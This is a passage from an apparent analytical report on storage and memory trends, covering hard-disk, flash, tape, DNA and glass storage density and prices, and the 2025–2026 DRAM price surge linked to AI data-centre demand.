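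However, Seagate has now solved the problems that held up the first generation, and the next steps reuse the same basic design. Its chief executive, Dave Mosley, told investors in October 2026 that the move from 4 to 5 terabytes per platter was going better than expected. Seagate has also demonstrated 8 terabytes per platter in the laboratory, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on Seagate's call. Ten such platters would make an 80-terabyte drive, so the laboratory result gives some support to Seagate's 2031 target.

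No comparable demonstration supports a 440-terabyte drive. With ten platters, each would need to hold 44 terabytes, more than five times the laboratory result. Even with 14 platters, each would need to hold 31 terabytes. If the makers reach 100 terabytes in 2030, capacity would have to grow 28% a year for the next six years to reach 440. A 140-terabyte drive in 2036 would hold only about 3.2 times as much as the best drive of 2026.

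### Shipments and prices in 2026

The total capacity shipped is more likely to grow tenfold than the capacity of the largest drive, because the average drive can catch up with the largest and factories can build more drives. In the quarter that ended on 2 October 2026, Western Digital shipped 248 exabytes, 22% more than a year earlier. ServerNews' *Квартальная выручка Seagate в ЦОД-сегменте подскочила на 63 %* (2026) reports that Seagate shipped 220 exabytes, up 21% from 182. At this rate, the two companies' combined shipments would grow tenfold in just under twelve years, compared with twenty years at the industry's growth rate from 2012 to 2025.

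Western Digital's finance chief, Kris Sennesael, said that the average price of a terabyte had risen 28% in a year. The company's quarterly revenue rose 55% over the same period, from $2.82 billion (Western Digital, 2025) to $4.381 billion, a figure that EconoTimes' *Western Digital Fiscal 2027 Q1 Revenue Rises 55% YoY* (2026) takes from the company's new earnings release. Capacity rose 22%, so revenue per terabyte rose about 27%, which matches Sennesael's figure within rounding.

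Seagate's revenue increased even more, from $2.629 billion to $4.233 billion, according to its earnings release, reproduced in Chinese by 杨 (2026) in *希捷科技发布2027财年第一财季财务业绩*.

| Quarter ending early October | Western Digital | Seagate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity shipped in 2026 (exabytes) | 248 | 220 |
| Revenue per terabyte, 2025 | $13.9 | $14.4 |
| Revenue per terabyte, 2026 | $17.7 | $19.2 |
| Change | +27% | +33% |

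Price rises of this size undo about two years of decline at the average rate of 2012 to 2025. Seagate charged more because data-centre operators wanted more disks than it could supply, not because disks had become harder to make. Its total cost of production rose only 13%, from $1.592 billion to $1.806 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*, and its cost per terabyte shipped fell by about 6%. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 39% to 57%.

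Prices could therefore fall sharply if demand weakened, but that would be a one-time drop, and over a decade prices have to follow costs. An analyst on Seagate's call noted that the yearly fall in cost per terabyte had slowed from 15% to mid-single digits. Seagate's finance chief, Gianluca Romano, blamed more expensive parts from outside suppliers. Even a steady 15% yearly fall would be less than the 20.6% needed for a tenfold gain in storage per dollar within a decade. At 6%, that gain would take about 37 years.

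### Can density support the growth in shipments?

Seagate told investors that it can increase the capacity it ships by about 25% a year without building more drives. At that rate, the capacity it ships would multiply by 9.3 in ten years, just short of tenfold. The rate is at the bottom of Monroe's forecast range for business storage up to 2030, but above the 19.5% annual growth in data-centre capacity needs that the research firm Gartner expects from 2024 to 2029.

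The 25% applies only to nearline drives, the high-capacity models that data centres use for data they need within moments. Nearline drives accounted for 198 of the 220 exabytes Seagate shipped in the quarter, and their shipments grew 24% in a year. Shipments of other drives stayed flat at about 22 exabytes. If nearline shipments grew 9.3-fold over a decade and other shipments did not grow at all, Seagate's total would rise about 8.5-fold.

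With a fixed number of drives, 25% growth means that the average drive must hold 25% more each year. Density has been growing at a third of that rate, but the average can rise faster than density for a while because the average drive holds much less than the best one. Tom's Hardware reports that Nidec, which makes most of the motors for disk drives, estimates that the industry shipped 125 million drives in the year to March 2025, over 60% of them nearline. That makes about 75 million nearline drives. If they carried 90% of the industry's 2025 capacity, as they do at Seagate, the average nearline drive held roughly 20 terabytes, less than half as much as the best drive of 2026.

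If average drive capacity grows 25% a year from 20 terabytes in 2025, it will reach 61 terabytes in 2030 and 186 in 2035. The biggest drive that Seagate plans to sell by 2030 holds about as much as that year's average, so nearly every drive would have to be the newest model. Under Western Digital's more ambitious roadmap, the average could keep growing at 25% a year until about 2032. After that, it could grow only as fast as the capacity of the biggest drive, and no maker has published a plan for a drive of 186 terabytes.

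Seagate's target is therefore believable for the next few years. Customers have reserved most of its nearline supply through 2028 under long-term agreements, some of which run to 2030. Meeting the target for a decade would require density growth to accelerate in a way that HAMR has not yet produced. If the capacity of the best drive instead keeps growing at the 13% a year of Seagate's roadmap, it will reach about 145 terabytes in 2036. The same number of nearline drives would then hold 3.3 times as much if the average drive stayed as far behind the best as it is now, and about seven times as much if the average caught up completely. A tenfold increase in capacity would therefore require between 1.4 and 3 times as many drives.

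Factories could probably build the additional drives. The industry sold more than four times as many drives in 2012 as it does now, although most were small models with far fewer platters and heads than a nearline drive. The obstacle is that the two largest makers, Seagate and Western Digital, don't want to build more. Both told investors in October that they would spend on increasing density rather than on producing more units, which also protects their margins.

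Toshiba, the smallest of the three, plans to double its 2025 production capacity for data-centre disks within its 2027 financial year and will spend about 60 billion yen ($380 million) on its plant in the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026). If the expansion wins customers from its rivals, they may have to build more drives too, which would raise total shipments and lower prices.

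## Flash memory, tape and their proposed successors

Flash memory has grown much faster than hard disks. Lauhoff and Shahidi report that from 2012 to 2025, the density of flash chips and the capacity that makers shipped both grew by more than 30% a year, fast enough for a tenfold increase in under nine years. The price per terabyte fell 17% a year, less than the 20.6% needed for a tenfold drop in a decade. Magnetic tape improved too slowly on all three measures to achieve a tenfold change in a decade.

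| | Level in 2025 | Growth per year, 2012–2025 | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash: areal density (gigabits per square inch) | 18,600 | 31% | 8.5 |
| Flash: capacity shipped (exabytes) | about 1,000 | 32% | 8.3 |
| Flash: capacity per dollar (gigabytes) | 14 | 20% | 12.4 |
| Tape: areal density (gigabits per square inch) | 20 | 19% | 13.2 |
| Tape: capacity shipped (exabytes, compressed) | 177 (in 2024) | 11% (to 2024) | 22 |
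| Tape: capacity per dollar (gigabytes, compressed) | 500 | 16% | 15.3 |

A terabyte of flash cost about $70 in 2025, nearly five times as much as a terabyte of disk, and the price has risen since.

### How a flash cell holds charge

A flash cell is a transistor, a switch that lets current through a channel when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. A thin film of silicon nitride, with insulating oxide on both sides, sits between the gate and the channel. As the Belgian chip research institute imec explains in *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology*, a high voltage on the gate makes electrons tunnel from the channel through the oxide into the nitride. They stay trapped there even when the power is off, and they raise the threshold. To read the cell, the chip applies a voltage that would switch on an empty cell but not a charged one, and checks whether current flows.

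According to Kim, Choi and colleagues' *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (2025), flash makers increased density until about 2013 by shrinking flat cells, down to a width of about 15 nanometres. They then began to stack cells instead. A factory lays down hundreds of alternating layers of conductor and oxide, etches narrow holes through the stack, and coats the wall of each hole with oxide, nitride and a silicon channel. A cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer.

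A cell can also hold more than one bit if the chip controls the amount of charge precisely enough. *STAR* (2025), a paper on solid-state drives, explains that three bits require eight distinguishable threshold voltages and four bits require sixteen.

Combining the two methods, a chip with 332 layers and three bits per cell stores 996 bits in each hole. The densest such chip holds about 29 gigabits per square millimetre, so each hole takes up roughly 34,000 square nanometres, including its share of the surrounding circuits. That is over a hundred times the area of a bit on the best hard disk, so flash is denser than disk only because its cells are stacked.

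### How many layers?

Kioxia, a Japanese maker, began volume production of a 332-layer chip in July 2026, according to the Chinese news report *韩日NAND竞争白热化* (许). Its Korean rival SK hynix is moving from 321 layers to 375 in its existing factories, TechSpot reports in *SK Hynix moves 375-layer NAND into mass production, replacing tungsten with molybdenum* (2026). Samsung has a chip with more than 400 layers but seems to be making it only in small numbers. In August an industry source told the Korean press that Samsung had not yet invested in most of the equipment for large-scale production. The company may reserve the chip for expensive phones and laptops, according to *Samsung's groundbreaking new storage could be limited to on-device AI products* (Shaik, 2026).

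Flash memory with fewer layers can be denser if its cells are packed more closely. Kioxia and its American partner Sandisk fit more data per square millimetre into 332 layers than Samsung does into 400, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Kioxia and Sandisk sample world's densest 3D NAND*. Samsung's next design should overtake theirs, since Downing (2026) reports in *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* that it holds 42 gigabits per square millimetre.

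The best flash of 2025 stored about 29 gigabits per square millimetre, so a tenfold increase by 2035 would mean about 290. Reaching that by stacking alone would require about 3,300 layers, and no maker has announced more than about 1,000. Forecasts for reaching even 1,000 layers have slipped. Kioxia predicted in 2024 that the industry would reach 1,000 layers and 100 gigabits per square millimetre by 2027, according to TechRadar's *SSD rival to Samsung reveals road to petabyte SSDs* (2024). By 2026 the industry had reached about a third of both figures.

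The usual date given for flash memory with about 1,000 layers is now 2030, and imec also expects it by then. Samsung has built a prototype that bonds two 450-layer stacks (Mujtaba, 2026, *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip*). To reach 100 gigabits per square millimetre in 2030, density would have to grow 28% a year from 2025, which is a little less than the past rate. It would then have to nearly triple by 2035 to complete a tenfold increase over the decade.

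Several problems get worse as the stack grows. The holes must keep the same width from top to bottom, because a cell in a narrower part behaves differently. imec expects a 1,000-layer stack to be about 30 micrometres thick, so a hole 80 nanometres wide, as in its test device, would be 375 times as deep as it is wide. Makers avoid etching such a hole in one go by building the stack in sections, but then they must line up the holes. Samsung's 400-layer chip has three sections. Its engineers, interviewed in Samsung's *V10 BV-NAND* (2026), say that stress in the many films also bent the wafers. They add that taller stacks increase the electrical load on each layer, which wastes power and slows the chip.

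Thinner layers would allow more cells in the same height. Kim and colleagues, some of whom work at Samsung, argue that makers have little choice, since a much taller stack would no longer fit into the chip's package. A conducting layer and its oxide are now about 40 nanometres thick together. But writing a cell takes more than 20 volts, which is more likely to break through the oxide between layers as it gets thinner. Neighbouring cells also disturb each other more, and trapped electrons drift along the nitride film from one cell to the next.

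Researchers have possible remedies for each problem. imec has made cells with air pockets between the layers, which reduce the interference at a spacing of 30 nanometres, though only in a device with a few layers. Kim and colleagues propose adding a ferroelectric material, which stays electrically polarised after the voltage is removed. Its field would help push electrons into the nitride, so the cell would need a lower voltage. They think this could take flash past 1,000 layers.

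### Why more bits per cell helps less each time

Going from three bits per cell to four adds a third to a chip's capacity, and going from four to five adds a quarter. Each added bit doubles the number of voltage levels a cell must distinguish. A tenfold gain over three-bit cells made this way would require 30 bits per cell, or about a billion levels.

Makers struggle to get beyond sixteen charge levels per cell. The chip has to add charge in small steps and check the level after each one, so writing becomes slower as the levels get closer together. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* describes a new circuit to limit this slowdown in a four-bit chip with a record density of 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. Charge also leaks from the cells over time, and when the levels are close together, a small loss is enough to change the data. Five-bit cells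 typically survive 100 to 1,000 rounds of writing and erasing, compared with 3,000 to 10,000 for three-bit cells, according to the survey *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025).

SK hynix may have found a way round this. It splits each cell into two halves and reads them together, which cuts the number of voltage levels by about two-thirds, as TrendForce reports in *SK hynix Unveils 5-Bit NAND That Splits Cells, Delivers 20× Faster Reads* (2026). Two halves with six levels each have 36 combinations, enough for the 32 that five bits require. However, splitting the cells adds manufacturing steps, and TechRadar predicts in the full title of *Samsung's biggest SSD rival has a clever plan to make SSD bigger* that drives will not get cheaper. Even if the design works well, the gain over today's four-bit chips is 25%, about as much as flash density has gained in ten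 months.

### Why tape has more room to grow

A tape cartridge contains more than a kilometre of plastic film coated with magnetic particles. The newest version of the standard format, LTO-10, holds up to 40 terabytes, close to the capacity of the largest hard disk. The tape stores less than a hundredth as much data per unit of area as the disk, but it has a much larger recording surface.

Tape is far from the heat limit that troubles disk makers. A bit on LTO-9 tape, the version before LTO-10, is 1,150 nanometres wide and 47 long, according to *The Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024), a talk by the head of tape research at IBM's Zurich laboratory. In 2020 IBM demonstrated bits of 56 by 36 nanometres, or 317 gigabits per square inch. That is about sixteen times the density of LTO-10 and would give a cartridge of 580 terabytes.

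Nearly all of the improvement came from narrower tracks, so the main difficulty is keeping the head on the track while a flexible film runs past it at several metres a second. Engineers leave a margin for the head's position error:

track width = 6√2 × σ + w,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and w is the width of the sensor that reads the track. IBM got σ down to 3.2 nanometres and used a disk-drive sensor 29 nanometres wide, which gives a track of 56 nanometres. With an error of 100 nanometres, the same sensor would need a track nearly 900 nanometres wide. A narrow sensor also picks up a weaker signal, so the demonstration required smaller particles, a smoother tape and better error correction too.

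Manufacturers have been slow to use this headroom in products. LTO density rose from about 12 gigabits per square inch in 2021 to 20 in 2025, or 14% a year. Growth is faster if IBM's own, denser format is included. On that basis, Lauhoff and Shahidi put it at 26% a year from 2012 to 2023 in their 2025 slides, just enough for a tenfold increase in a decade.

The industry's roadmaps project faster progress. INSIC, the storage industry's research consortium, expected in its 2019 roadmap that tape would reach 278 gigabits per square inch by 2029, according to a summary of a talk at CERN. To meet that target, tape would have to become fourteen times as dense as LTO-10 in about four years. The 2024 roadmap projects density growth of 28% a year and a cartridge of about 576 terabytes by 2034, a figure quoted by MagStor, which sells tape drives. That would in effect turn IBM's 2020 demonstration into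 a product after fourteen years. To reach 576 terabytes, cartridge capacity would have to grow 40% a year from 2026, whereas it grew about 17% a year from LTO-9 to LTO-10. DSHR considers even density growth of 28% a year optimistic.

Tape sales are less promising than tape density. Tape makers shipped a record 176.5 exabytes in 2024 but 160.3 in 2025 (Fritts, 2026, *LTO Tape Shipments Up 57% in Q1 2026*). Shipments in the first quarter of 2026 were 57% higher than a year earlier, but one good quarter does little to change the longer trend. Growth since 2012 averages about 9% a year if the 2025 decline is included and 11% if it is not. These totals assume that compression shrinks customers' data 2.5-fold. Without that assumption, the industry shipped about 71 exabytes in 2024, and a terabyte of tape costs around $5 rather than $2.

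Tape's small market helps explain the slow progress. LTO cartridges brought in $0.51 billion in 2021, compared with $28 billion for hard disks and $68.6 billion for flash, according to IBM data in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), on DSHR's Blog. Lauhoff and Shahidi say more investment would bring higher densities sooner, which is plausible, but the sales that would pay for it are small.

### DNA, glass and ceramic

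The US National Academies cite an industry roadmap under which storage density must increase tenfold to a hundredfold by 2037. They see only two kinds of candidate for achieving this, DNA and inorganic media such as glass and ceramic. That seems too pessimistic about tape, since IBM's tape demonstration would already provide a tenfold increase.

DNA has by far the highest theoretical density. It is a chain built from four kinds of chemical base, so each base can represent two bits. A machine writes data by synthesising short strands and reads it by sequencing them. *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems* (El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis, 2026) puts the capacity at 455 exabytes per gram. At that density, about 35 grams could hold as much as all the world's storage in 2025, which was about 16 zettabytes. Real systems hold less because synthesis produces strands of only 100 to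 300 bases, and each strand needs an address that shows where its data belong. In one of the paper's examples, the address takes up 45 of 100 bases.

The obstacle to DNA storage is the cost of writing data, which requires synthesizing DNA. El-Shaikh and colleagues estimate that DNA storage must become eight to nine orders of magnitude cheaper to compete with existing archives. If tape costs $5 a terabyte, a gap of eight orders of magnitude puts DNA at roughly $500 million a terabyte. Synthesis prices have fallen 16.7% a year, and they assume that tape gets 10% cheaper each year, so on current trends DNA would catch up in 2332. Lantz puts the fall in synthesis prices at 13.5% a year, while IBM says tape has been getting 14% cheaper. At those rates DNA would never catch up. To close the gap by 2035, synthesis prices would have to fall at least 84% a year.

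Glass is much closer to being practical. In Microsoft's Project Silica, extremely short laser pulses leave tiny marks in hundreds of layers inside a glass plate, and a microscope reads the marks. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, reports 4.8 terabytes in a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. A cheaper glass holds 2 terabytes. Heating tests suggest the marks would last more than 10,000 years.

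Despite its layers, the denser plate stores only about as much data per cubic millimetre as an LTO-10 cartridge. Its advantage is that an archive would never need to copy the data to new media. Black (2026), who directed the research, says in *Project Silica* that there is little benefit in storing more than a terabyte per plate. The important measure is how fast a system can write per dollar of equipment.

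In Microsoft's fastest demonstration, four laser beams wrote 8.2 megabytes a second. Lantz put the price of a suitable laser at about $100,000 in 2024. If such a laser ran continuously for five years, it would write 1,300 terabytes, so the laser alone would cost $77 a terabyte. Microsoft's simulations suggest that 16 beams could work without overheating the glass, which would cut that cost to about $19.

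| Medium | Density | Writing speed | Rough cost of a terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTO-10 tape | 1.4 gigabits per cubic millimetre | 400 megabytes a second | $5 (tape only) |
| Glass | 1.3 gigabits per cubic millimetre | 3 megabytes a second, or 8 with four beams in cheaper glass | $77 (laser only) |
| DNA | 455 exabytes per gram, in theory | kilobytes a second | $500 million |

Ceramic storage is similar to glass storage. The German company Cerabyte uses a laser to make patterns of tiny holes in a ceramic film, so its costs will also depend on how much data a laser can write in its lifetime.

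### Will any of them arrive by 2035?

Lauhoff and Shahidi conclude that tape, disk and flash will have no viable alternative within ten years. Monroe is more hopeful. He and Johns include emerging media in their forecasts of business storage up to 2035, according to Fujifilm's *The Sustainable Preservation of Enterprise Data*. Both sides have commercial ties. Lauhoff and Shahidi work in IBM's tape division, and Cerabyte, Fujifilm and IBM sponsored Monroe and Johns's report.

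IBM's case against DNA is strong, but newer results have weakened its case against glass. In March 2024 Lantz gave 8 kilobytes a second as the best published speed for writing to glass. Microsoft has since published speeds 400 times as fast with one beam and about 1,000 times as fast with four. Black now says the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

The price of the lasers may still keep the technology off the market. Microsoft finished the research in 2025 and has announced no product. DSHR's Blog praises the technology but predicts that it will fail, because lasers will get cheap only if a large market for them appears, and archives are too small to provide one. The other big cloud companies would also hesitate to entrust their archives to a competitor's technology. Matching the tape industry's 2024 shipments would take about 270,000 lasers at the four-beam speed,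 which would cost $27 billion at the 2024 price, more than fifty times the yearly revenue from tape cartridges. An order of that size would surely bring the price down, but no one has a reason to place it before the price falls.

A cloud company might still adopt glass for some of its archives by 2035. This would hardly affect the world's total storage, so IBM's judgment is probably right for forecasting capacity.

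### Physics or manufacturing cost?

Known physics seems to allow a tenfold gain in flash density. Imec hopes to replace round holes with trenches that have cells on both walls some time after 2030. *The success story of NAND Flash memory*, a 2023 imec article, estimates that this would triple the number of cells in a given space. A 1,000-layer chip with trenches would then store about 300 gigabits per square millimetre, slightly more than ten times the 2025 figure. However, imec's test device had only three layers.

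Cost is the nearer limit. If a square inch of flash had cost the same to make each year, density growth of 31% a year would have cut the price of a terabyte by 24% a year. It actually fell by 17%, which implies that the price of a square inch rose about 9% a year and roughly tripled between 2012 and 2025. Disk prices, by contrast, fell faster than density rose. StorageNewsletter explains that each added layer of flash also adds manufacturing work, so cost per bit does not fall in step with density. Samsung's plan to bond two stacks has the same weakness, since a chip with twice the layers uses two processed wafers. If prices keep lagging behind density as they have since 2012, a tenfold gain in density by 2035 would bring roughly a fivefold gain in capacity per dollar.

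Flash prices might continue to fall after density stops rising. According to DSHR, the storage researcher Ethan Miller argues that once makers can no longer add layers or shrink cells, they will keep using factories they have already paid for, which will make flash cheaper. But paying off a factory lowers costs only once, so this could not keep prices falling by a fifth every year for a decade.

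## Working memory and the price reversal of 2025 and 2026

Before 2025 the price of DRAM, a computer's working memory, was falling even more slowly than the price of flash, but then it rose. In July 2025, 32 gigabytes of DDR5, the current standard type, cost $90 in a US sale. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the average US price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit at about $675 in late November 2026. Most of the new demand came from companies building AI data centres, which need memory in ordinary servers and beside every AI chip.

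### How a DRAM cell works

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, which is a pair of conducting surfaces with a thin insulator between them. A charged capacitor stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. To read the cell, the chip switches on the transistor, which connects the capacitor to a long wire that hundreds of cells share. The charge spreads into the wire and slightly changes its voltage, and an amplifier detects the change. Reading disturbs the charge, so the chip writes the bit back. Charge also leaks, so the chip has to rewrite every cell many times a second.

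The wire starts at half the supply voltage V, so the change that the amplifier has to detect is

ΔV = (V/2) × C / (C + C_wire),

where C is the capacitance of the cell, meaning the charge it holds per volt, and C_wire is that of the wire. Suppose V is 1.1 volts and the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell. The signal is then 0.11 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance cuts the signal to 0.06 volts, which is easier to confuse with noise, and the smaller charge leaks away sooner.

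Capacitance is proportional to the area of the two surfaces and inversely proportional to the distance between them. A cell with a smaller footprint therefore needs a taller capacitor or a thinner insulator. Makers already build capacitors as pillars dozens of times as high as they are wide, and taller ones tend to lean against their neighbours. If the insulator is too thin, electrons tunnel through it. Flash makers got around a similar problem by stacking cells in hundreds of layers, but stacking DRAM is much harder because every cell contains a bulky capacitor.

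Density still improves, but slowly. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's newest process, 1c, gets about 70% more bits from a wafer than 1a, which is two generations older. That is about 30% per generation, so a tenfold gain would take nearly nine generations, or about 17 years at the recent pace of one every two years.

A different layout might help a little. Today's cell covers 6F², where F is the width of the smallest feature the factory can make. The Chinese maker CXMT is betting on a 4F² design, which would fit at most 50% more cells into the same area. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) cites, in a linked report, the president of Micron, the largest American maker, as saying that the company has studied the idea for 20 years and sees no workable way to keep shrinking it.

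### Why AI models need so much memory close to the chip

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Storing them takes the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits, or two bytes, needs

70 × 10⁹ × 2 = 140 gigabytes.

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory and its newer B300 has 288, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The model would fit on an H200 with almost no room for anything else.

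The model also needs memory for the intermediate results that the chip keeps for every token (a word or part of a word) in a conversation. Suppose the model has 80 layers and keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. That comes to 0.33 megabytes a token, or 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. A B300 could hold the model and four such conversations. Storing each parameter in four bits would shrink the model to 35 gigabytes, though this usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

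Bandwidth matters as much as capacity. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of parameters. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most 34 tokens a second for a single conversation, however fast its arithmetic is. The DGX Spark desktop reads 273 gigabytes a second and would produce about four, but only if the parameters were cut to eight bits to fit in its memory. One pass through the parameters can serve many conversations at once, but each conversation takes up more memory. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the chip reads less but still has to store them all.

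AI chips get this bandwidth from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Makers stack several DRAM chips, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mount the stack beside the processor on a shared silicon base. HBM moves data about ten times as fast as ordinary DRAM, according to Burch's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026).

### Sixty years of falling prices

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* found that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell by about a factor of ten every five years from 1957 to 2020. The longest series, retail prices collected by the retired computer science professor John McCallum, shows a fall of 36% a year up to 2018. A second series, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, shows a fall of 33% a year from 1991 to 2019. Both are in constant 2020 dollars. AI Impacts could not establish where the second series' data came from, and it may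 share data with the first, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

After 2010, the fall in memory prices slowed to 15% a year in McCallum's series and 12% in the other. At those rates, a tenfold drop takes about 14 and 18 years respectively, so prices were falling too slowly to meet the ten-year threshold long before the shortage.

Shop prices from just before the shortage suggest that the slow pace continued. DDR3, an older type of memory, cost $11.85 a gigabyte in 2011, in 2024 dollars. By mid-2025, DDR4 cost about $1.50 a gigabyte and DDR5 about $2.80. At those rates, a tenfold fall in price would take roughly 15 years based on the DDR4 price and 22 years based on the DDR5 price, though each estimate rests on only two prices.

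### How far prices rose

Large customers buy memory at contract prices, which they usually negotiate with the makers every quarter. These prices are the best guide to what computer companies and data centres pay. *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, published by the market research firm TrendForce on 29 October 2025, raised the firm's forecast for that quarter's increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, and much larger increases followed.

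| Quarter | DRAM contract price, TrendForce forecast | DRAM contract price, estimates reported in October 2026 | Flash contract price, TrendForce forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +18–23% | | |
| Q1 2026 | +90–95% | | |
| Q2 2026 | up to +63% | about +80% | up to +75% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (servers only) | about +40% | |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% | about +20% | +15–20% |

*Will RAM Ever Be Cheap Again?*, by the blogger soychristian, quotes TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure comes from TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2*, the third-quarter figure from the price tracker DRAMeXchange, and the fourth-quarter figure from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). The higher estimates come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). None of these figures is adjusted for inflation.

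Compounding the top of each TrendForce forecast gives a 5.3-fold rise in memory prices between the third quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026, or 7.3-fold with the higher estimates for the last three quarters. By August 2026, memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, to more than five times their earlier level, according to a J.P. Morgan report cited by TechSpot. Some American cloud companies paid less because their long-term agreements limit price increases.

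Retail prices rose about as much. The kit that cost $90 in July 2025 cost $459 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *One year into the AI-induced RAM apocalypse* (2026), and the cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5 cost $379, or about $12 a gigabyte. Even DDR4 became expensive. Sozinov's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago* gives a price of $25 for a one-gigabyte chip.

The longest comparison uses Stanford's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that continues McCallum's series from mid-2024 with the cheapest new memory on Amazon each month. In early August 2026 it showed DDR5 at $11.41 to $13.28 a gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels* found that memory last cost that much in 2008 without adjusting for inflation, and in 2011 in constant 2024 dollars. The 2007 date in the headline came from the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who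 said the shortage had undone about 20 years of progress, though 15 years is more accurate after adjusting for inflation.

Estimates for flash disagree more. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that contract and retail prices had risen 50% to 100% since the crisis began, whereas Burch gives a rise of more than 500% by February. TechSpot's range is almost certainly too low, judging by revenue. According to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), TrendForce forecast in November that flash sales would grow 29% to $419 billion in 2027, which implies about $325 billion in 2026. IBM's figures for 2025, roughly 1,000 exabytes at $70 a terabyte, imply sales of $70 billion. Even if shipments grew 32% in 2026, their average rate since 2012, the average price must have risen about 3.5-fold, though TrendForce and IBM may define the market differently.

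### Why the factories could not keep up

The shortage began with orders for 2026 and beyond. In October 2025, OpenAI was reportedly planning to take up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK hynix, or 40% of the world's output. Buyers rushed to secure supplies, and stocks had fallen from 9.5 weeks' worth in July to three weeks' worth by early December.

Burch calculates that a full 10-gigawatt OpenAI data-centre cluster would need only about 3 million wafers, less than 30% of a year's supply at 900,000 a month. She suggests that the company may be buying up memory to stop people running AI on their own devices. This is speculation, and the numbers do not support it well. A South Korean presidential adviser said the 900,000 wafers were for 2029, and the two makers together could produce only about 1.3 million a month in February 2026, so OpenAI could not have been taking most of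 their output when prices began to rise sharply.

Makers responded by moving production to the customers who paid most. Samsung announced in November 2025 that it would convert some flash lines to DRAM, and in December Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand. TrendForce (2026) noted in May that HBM's growing share of wafers left less capacity for ordinary DRAM. Ordinary server memory also competed for that capacity. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that makers keep shifting lines from phones and PCs to servers and that the supply for PCs may shrink in 2027.

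HBM prices reacted late because makers set them once a year. According to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), HBM cost about as much per bit as ordinary DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, although it costs roughly three times as much to make. Makers had little reason to keep selling it so cheaply. DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) forecasts that contract prices will rise severalfold in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 a gigabit for HBM4, the next generation, or $24 to $44 a gigabyte. At those prices, the memory alone for the 70-billion-parameter model would cost between $3,400 and $6,200.

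A new factory takes three to five years from groundbreaking to meaningful output, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. A factory begun when prices jumped in late 2025 would therefore reach that point between late 2028 and late 2030. Some projects were already under way by then, and SK hynix expects to open a large plant in February 2027. For flash, TrendForce forecasts that meaningful expansion is unlikely before late 2027 or 2028, according to I-Connect007's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*.

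Forecasters disagree about when prices will fall. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, predicts that 2027 will be the worst year and that demand will exceed supply beyond 2030. In its main forecast of 27 November 2026, TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to rise more slowly through 2027, level off in the second half and fall in 2028. Morales (2026) contrasts the two views in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Flash contract prices should fall sooner, in 2027, when the market is expected to be oversupplied.

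TrendForce has the better case. Some cloud companies began cutting orders in the last quarter of 2026, and suppliers worry that American policy could slow data-centre construction. *Memory Prices Soar* (TrendForce, 2026) also estimated in August that DRAM and flash would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, a share that cannot grow much further. SK hynix, meanwhile, benefits if customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts. Supply could still be tight for the next few quarters. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce expects total output to grow in 2027, so the sources probably mean the supply left for smaller buyers.

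### More memory for AI, less for everyone else

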